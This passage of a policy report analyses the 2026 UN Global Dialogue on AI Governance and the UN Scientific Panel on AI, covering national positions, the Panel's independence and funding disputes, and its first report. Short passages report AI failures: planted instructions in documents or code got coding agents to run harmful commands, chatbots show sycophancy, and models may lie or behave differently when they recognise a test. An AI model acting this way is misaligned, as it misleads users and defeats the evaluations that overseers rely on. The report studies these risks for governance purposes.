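The United States had made its position clear well before Geneva. It did not block resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. But it voiced its opposition at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue in New York (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). By June a State Department official acknowledged some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

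The US sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, while many other countries sent ministers. Strickland argued that voluntary cooperation between government and industry is the only approach to AI security that can keep up with the technology, because companies understand where AI is heading and governments don't. Strickland also promoted exports of American AI to partner countries. Companies do know more about their own models, but that could equally be a reason to require them to share what they know.

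China took nearly the opposite position on the UN. Its industry minister called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance, said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and promoted Chinese open-source models as a cheap way to develop it. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that countries should be able to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026)).

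China is also building its own institution. On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be independent but guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. It could support the UN's work or draw attention away from it.

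The EU emphasized science most. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), it argued that political debate about AI had moved ahead of the evidence and that the Panel must be free of outside pressure. It also warned against a race to the bottom and offered its own experience with risk-based rules. That experience is mixed, since by August the EU had postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

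For most developing countries, AI is first a question of development, as Uruguay said on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, their main negotiating bloc. Uruguay asked for permanent support for capacity-building, new sources of finance, and a Dialogue that leads to action. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that countries may come to depend on foreign AI systems trained on their own national data. Indonesia's minister summed up a common view as "capacity before compliance". Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, urged governments not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law. It named no country, but was presumably referring in part to export controls on chips.

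A few governments wanted binding rules. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles are not enough, and Bahrain is leading early work on a study for a global AI treaty.

El Salvador, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the EU all spoke in favour of international cooperation on AI at the Dialogue in Geneva, less than two weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI. El Salvador also co-chaired the Dialogue. The countries at the Dialogue therefore cannot all be sorted into an American camp and a Chinese one.

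### Complaints from civil society

Civil society groups generally welcomed the Dialogue but were less happy with how it worked. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called it a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are becoming fewer. Participants at a meeting straight afterwards asked for more than symbolic inclusion, and for more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda and use the submissions (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

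According to Richardson, African representatives complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of global meetings, and some suggested an "AI passport". The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries, but this funding doesn't help experts who are refused visas.

CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request from other critics that the co-chairs' summary include "red lines" against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None of these prohibitions appears among the four areas of convergence. At least one was probably never realistic, because the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI.

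The co-chairs replied in part, telling the Global Network Initiative's meeting that the work ahead included institutional follow-through, deeper regional inclusion and capacity-building before 2027. In the closing session, Tammsaar had already conceded that the world has enough principles but lacks practical mechanisms, and had relayed a challenge to governments to come to New York with specific commitments that have backing. The initiative's account includes no direct answer from the co-chairs on who shapes the agenda.

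### From Geneva to New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have 199 days from their appointment to prepare. Tammsaar said the teams behind the Geneva meeting had worked on it for 249 days, and those teams didn't have to get governments to agree on anything.

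The common understandings will feed into the Assembly's review of the whole Compact. The resolution places this review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens four months after the May meeting, although Tanner and colleagues write that the meeting coincides with the review. The resolution also provides for the Dialogue to meet every year, although some participants in a discussion that they summarise thought it had a mandate to meet only once more. However, the resolution names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and the review could end the arrangement.

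Governments are most likely to agree on capacity-building, which nearly all of them support in some form, though they may still disagree over who pays. Agreeing on common tests for frontier models looks much harder while the US opposes global standards. If the consultations fail, the review will have to start from two co-chairs' summaries that no government has endorsed.

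## The Scientific Panel on AI, its independence, and how its work differs from the Board's

The United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. How seriously governments take the report will depend partly on who they think controls the Panel, and they were arguing about that before the Panel existed.

### The rules and how they changed

Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. UN employees are ineligible, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. Every year the Panel must produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive report on existing research into non-military AI, and it may add thematic briefs.

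Negotiators tightened most of these rules between the UN General Assembly's second draft and the final text.

| Subject | Second draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Encourages candidates to disclose them | Requires candidates to disclose them, and members to keep doing so |
| UN employees | No bar | May not be members |
| Members from one country or employer | No limit | At most two |
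| Sessions with the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary, and public |
| Military AI | Describes the Compact as non-military | Excludes it from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue |

The UN General Assembly's fourth draft already had nearly all of these changes, though not the limit on nationality. It also omitted a line from the second draft about giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The final text restored that line, perhaps as a concession to developing countries. They had wanted governments to have more say in nominations, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 of them.

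The second draft asked for disclosure of "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The final rule is stricter because it demands disclosure of all conflicts, but looser because it no longer mentions perceived ones. The UN General Assembly requires publication of donations, but not of these disclosures.

The resolution doesn't set detailed working principles because governments couldn't agree on them, so the Panel itself has to decide how to choose evidence, review drafts and settle disagreements.

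### The appointment of the 40 members

The open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only the United States, China and Germany have more than one member, with two each.

On 12 February 2026 the US asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. The US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

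The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the Panel can't regulate anything, so she is objecting more to what the UN might do next than to the Panel's terms.

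Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39.

Supporters had different hopes for the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance. The EU and its partners said the Panel's legitimacy would depend on its scientific excellence and independence. The UK asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. That request is reasonable, but it also shows how soon governments began suggesting priorities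 to an independent body.

### Is the Panel independent?

The argument for the Panel's design is roughly that governments need a common body of evidence about AI, and will trust it only if nobody with a stake in the outcome controls it. By this argument, the Panel's rules prevent such control, so governments can trust what it publishes.

Of the reasons for having the Panel, governments' need for evidence is the easiest to defend. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Even governments with experts rely mostly on the test data that developers choose to share. Governments already have the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs and that the Panel cites repeatedly. But the Panel has a mandate from the General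 Assembly, and it covers subjects well outside frontier safety, such as farming and schools.

Governments may trust evidence even when an interested party has some control over it. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives them a chance to weaken the text, but a government that has approved every line presumably finds it harder to disown the result. Oweke warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can end up irrelevant to them. During the negotiations over the Scientific Panel on AI, developing countries asked for a loose channel through which governments could give it administrative guidance, but rich countries refused.

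Bengio defended the separation at the launch of the Panel's report, according to the United Nations transcript. He distinguished truth from preferences and argued that mixing them distorts the truth, as he thinks has happened to some extent with the IPCC's summary. Speed is another reason for the separation, since an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years and an account of AI that old would be useless.

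The Panel still has some contact with governments. Its co-chairs met the General Assembly in an informal session on 19 June 2026 (United Nations, 2026, transcript), and Bengio said that member states asked many questions about the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. The Panel has also offered to take on new tasks from member states. That makes it less likely to become irrelevant, but gives governments some influence over its agenda.

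The rules make it hard for any one government or company to dictate a finding, but they do less to prevent subtler influence. The claim that they prevent control is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms, according to Oweke. They can't outvote the other 36, and they probably know things about frontier models that academics don't. But they also help to assess an industry that pays them, and the limit of two members per affiliation doesn't address interests that several firms share.

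The Panel's funding also raises questions about its independence. The resolution gave the Panel no new budget, and its secretariat says the work would have been impossible without its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the Panel named these donors without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. They don't claim that anyone has captured the Panel, and Dignum, who sat on the Advisory Body that proposed it, is not an obvious opponent.

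The criticism sharpened in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that an investigation by the British newspaper Byline Times had found close ties between the Panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Panel assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties don't show that a donor changed a finding, but they are a reason not to rely on a promise of independence alone.

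The UN's general position, set out before this dispute, is that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, that UN officials do not review or approve the findings, and that the secretariat does not direct the science. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they were independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Panel says that its members have promised not to take instructions from anyone and that it had full discretion over the report's content.

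These replies address the concern about instructions well, but they do much less to address the risk that a member will go easy on an employer, or the influence of a donor whose interests everyone involved already knows.

The UN is also more closely involved in the Panel's work than governments intended. Oweke says that member states did not want the UN's technology office to run the secretariat, but Gill, who heads that office, coordinates the secretariat. Nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs for the report. Three people from the United Nations University, whose researchers also draft the Board's briefs, helped edit and draft the report. These three answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administration.

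Tucker and colleagues suggest publishing each Panel member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does, and setting up a standing committee that can make members step aside from a subject. The IPCC keeps its members' disclosures confidential but has a committee to review them. The Panel could at least do the same, though publishing the disclosures would be better and would cost very little.

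### The report of July 2026

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, said the members wrote the text in about a month and a half.

The report shows some signs of haste. Its executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. A later chapter gives what seems to be the original finding, that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940.

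The report represents a broad consensus, so no member has to agree with every point. Ressa described it as the minimum that all 40 could accept. This makes its warnings more credible, since members from the US, China and Russia all signed up to them. But the Panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus, and Tucker and colleagues fairly object that readers can't see where the members disagreed.

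The Panel's central warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma": if governments act now they act on weak evidence, and if they wait for strong evidence it may be too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supports this with findings from many fields:

- The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
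- Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. American institutions made 59 such models, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13.
- By planting instructions in documents or code that popular AI coding agents read, attackers got them to run harmful commands, at worst in 84% of attempts.
- Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.
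- Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

Most of the benefits in the report come with conditions. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but the screening worked because a network of clinics could treat those who needed it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in maths practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later test without it.

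Some of the Panel's figures are already out of date. It cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A yearly report can't stay current at this rate of change, which is a good argument for the thematic briefs.

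In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the Panel for defining AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning people or design. Salvaggio compares this with the 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which referred to "human-defined objectives", and with the EU's AI Act, which says that AI systems are "designed". Salvaggio thinks governments will copy the omission into their policies and lose sight of who is responsible.

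This is partly right. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, although companies trained the chatbots and chose to release them. But elsewhere the Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and it devotes a section to the few firms that make those decisions.

Salvaggio is less convincing when he attributes a model's lies to developers' prompts and optimisation. Developers can be responsible for behaviour they didn't want and don't understand, and OpenAI's trouble explaining GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research suggests that this happens. The Panel could fix its definition by adding the people who build AI and keep everything it says about deception.

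### Two accounts of deception

The Panel's report came out a little over three months after the Board's brief on AI deception. The two bodies agree on most of the science, and the Panel's definition of deception is very close to the Board's. Both warn that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and neither knows of a reliable way to detect this.

Bengio belongs to both bodies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly have broadly accepted the Panel's version, so a government that distrusts the Secretary-General's advisers has less reason to dismiss it.

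The Board covers deception in more depth, with a whole brief on it, while the Panel gives it a few passages in a 58-page report. The Panel is stronger on consequences outside the laboratory. The Board counts flattery as a form of deception, but the Panel mostly treats it as a separate danger and links it to mental health crises and deaths. The Panel's report describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot urged him to "come home" in their last exchange.

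The Board asks governments for shared evaluation standards, closer cooperation and early action, whereas the Panel is not supposed to recommend anything. At the launch, both of the Panel's co-chairs declined to say whether an international body should test models before release. Yet the Panel writes that AI agents (systems that act on their own) require action, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. In practice, the rule against recommendations seems to stop the Panel from endorsing a particular institution but leave it fairly free to say which way policy should go.

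### Could the Panel write about verification?

The Panel says very little about verification, and uses the word to mean "assessing whether AI systems function as intended", whereas the Board uses it to mean checking a party's claims. A state could break an agreement by training a model even if the model works exactly as intended. The Panel calls verification in its own sense an open challenge, and adds only that international coordination could reduce global risks.

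The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes" from the Panel's work. Although the Board's brief starts from an arms race, most of what the Board wants to check is civilian. Private companies train frontier models on commercial chips, often in rented data centres. The Panel could review how well satellites find such data centres, or whether a power meter can resist tampering, without discussing weapons.

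The Panel has already covered a subject with obvious military uses. Its report discusses at length Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. However, the Panel does observe the ban by leaving out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

Sites that serve both civilian and military purposes are harder cases. If a data centre trains a customer-service model in March and a targeting system in April, inspectors who check only the March run can't be sure of much. The Panel could explain this problem in general terms, but it couldn't assess how to verify a limit on the targeting system. A government that opposed inspections might also claim that the whole subject was military, and the Panel would have to decide whether to dispute this.

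The rule against prescribing policy would remove less from the Board's brief. The Panel could estimate how many training runs the Board's reporting scheme would catch and compare its cost with that of inspections, but it could not tell states to adopt the scheme. Most of the brief is technical analysis of this kind, so most of it would remain if the Panel wrote it instead.

A less noticed but possibly more important limit is that the Panel synthesises existing research, and much of the research on verification between states comes from a small group of people, several of whom advised the Board. Until researchers outside this group test meters and inspection methods, the Panel would have little to add on verification.

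In July, the Panel listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety, financial markets and whether governance measures work. The list didn't include verification, but in September the Panel published a brief on losing control of AI agents, which wasn't on the list either.
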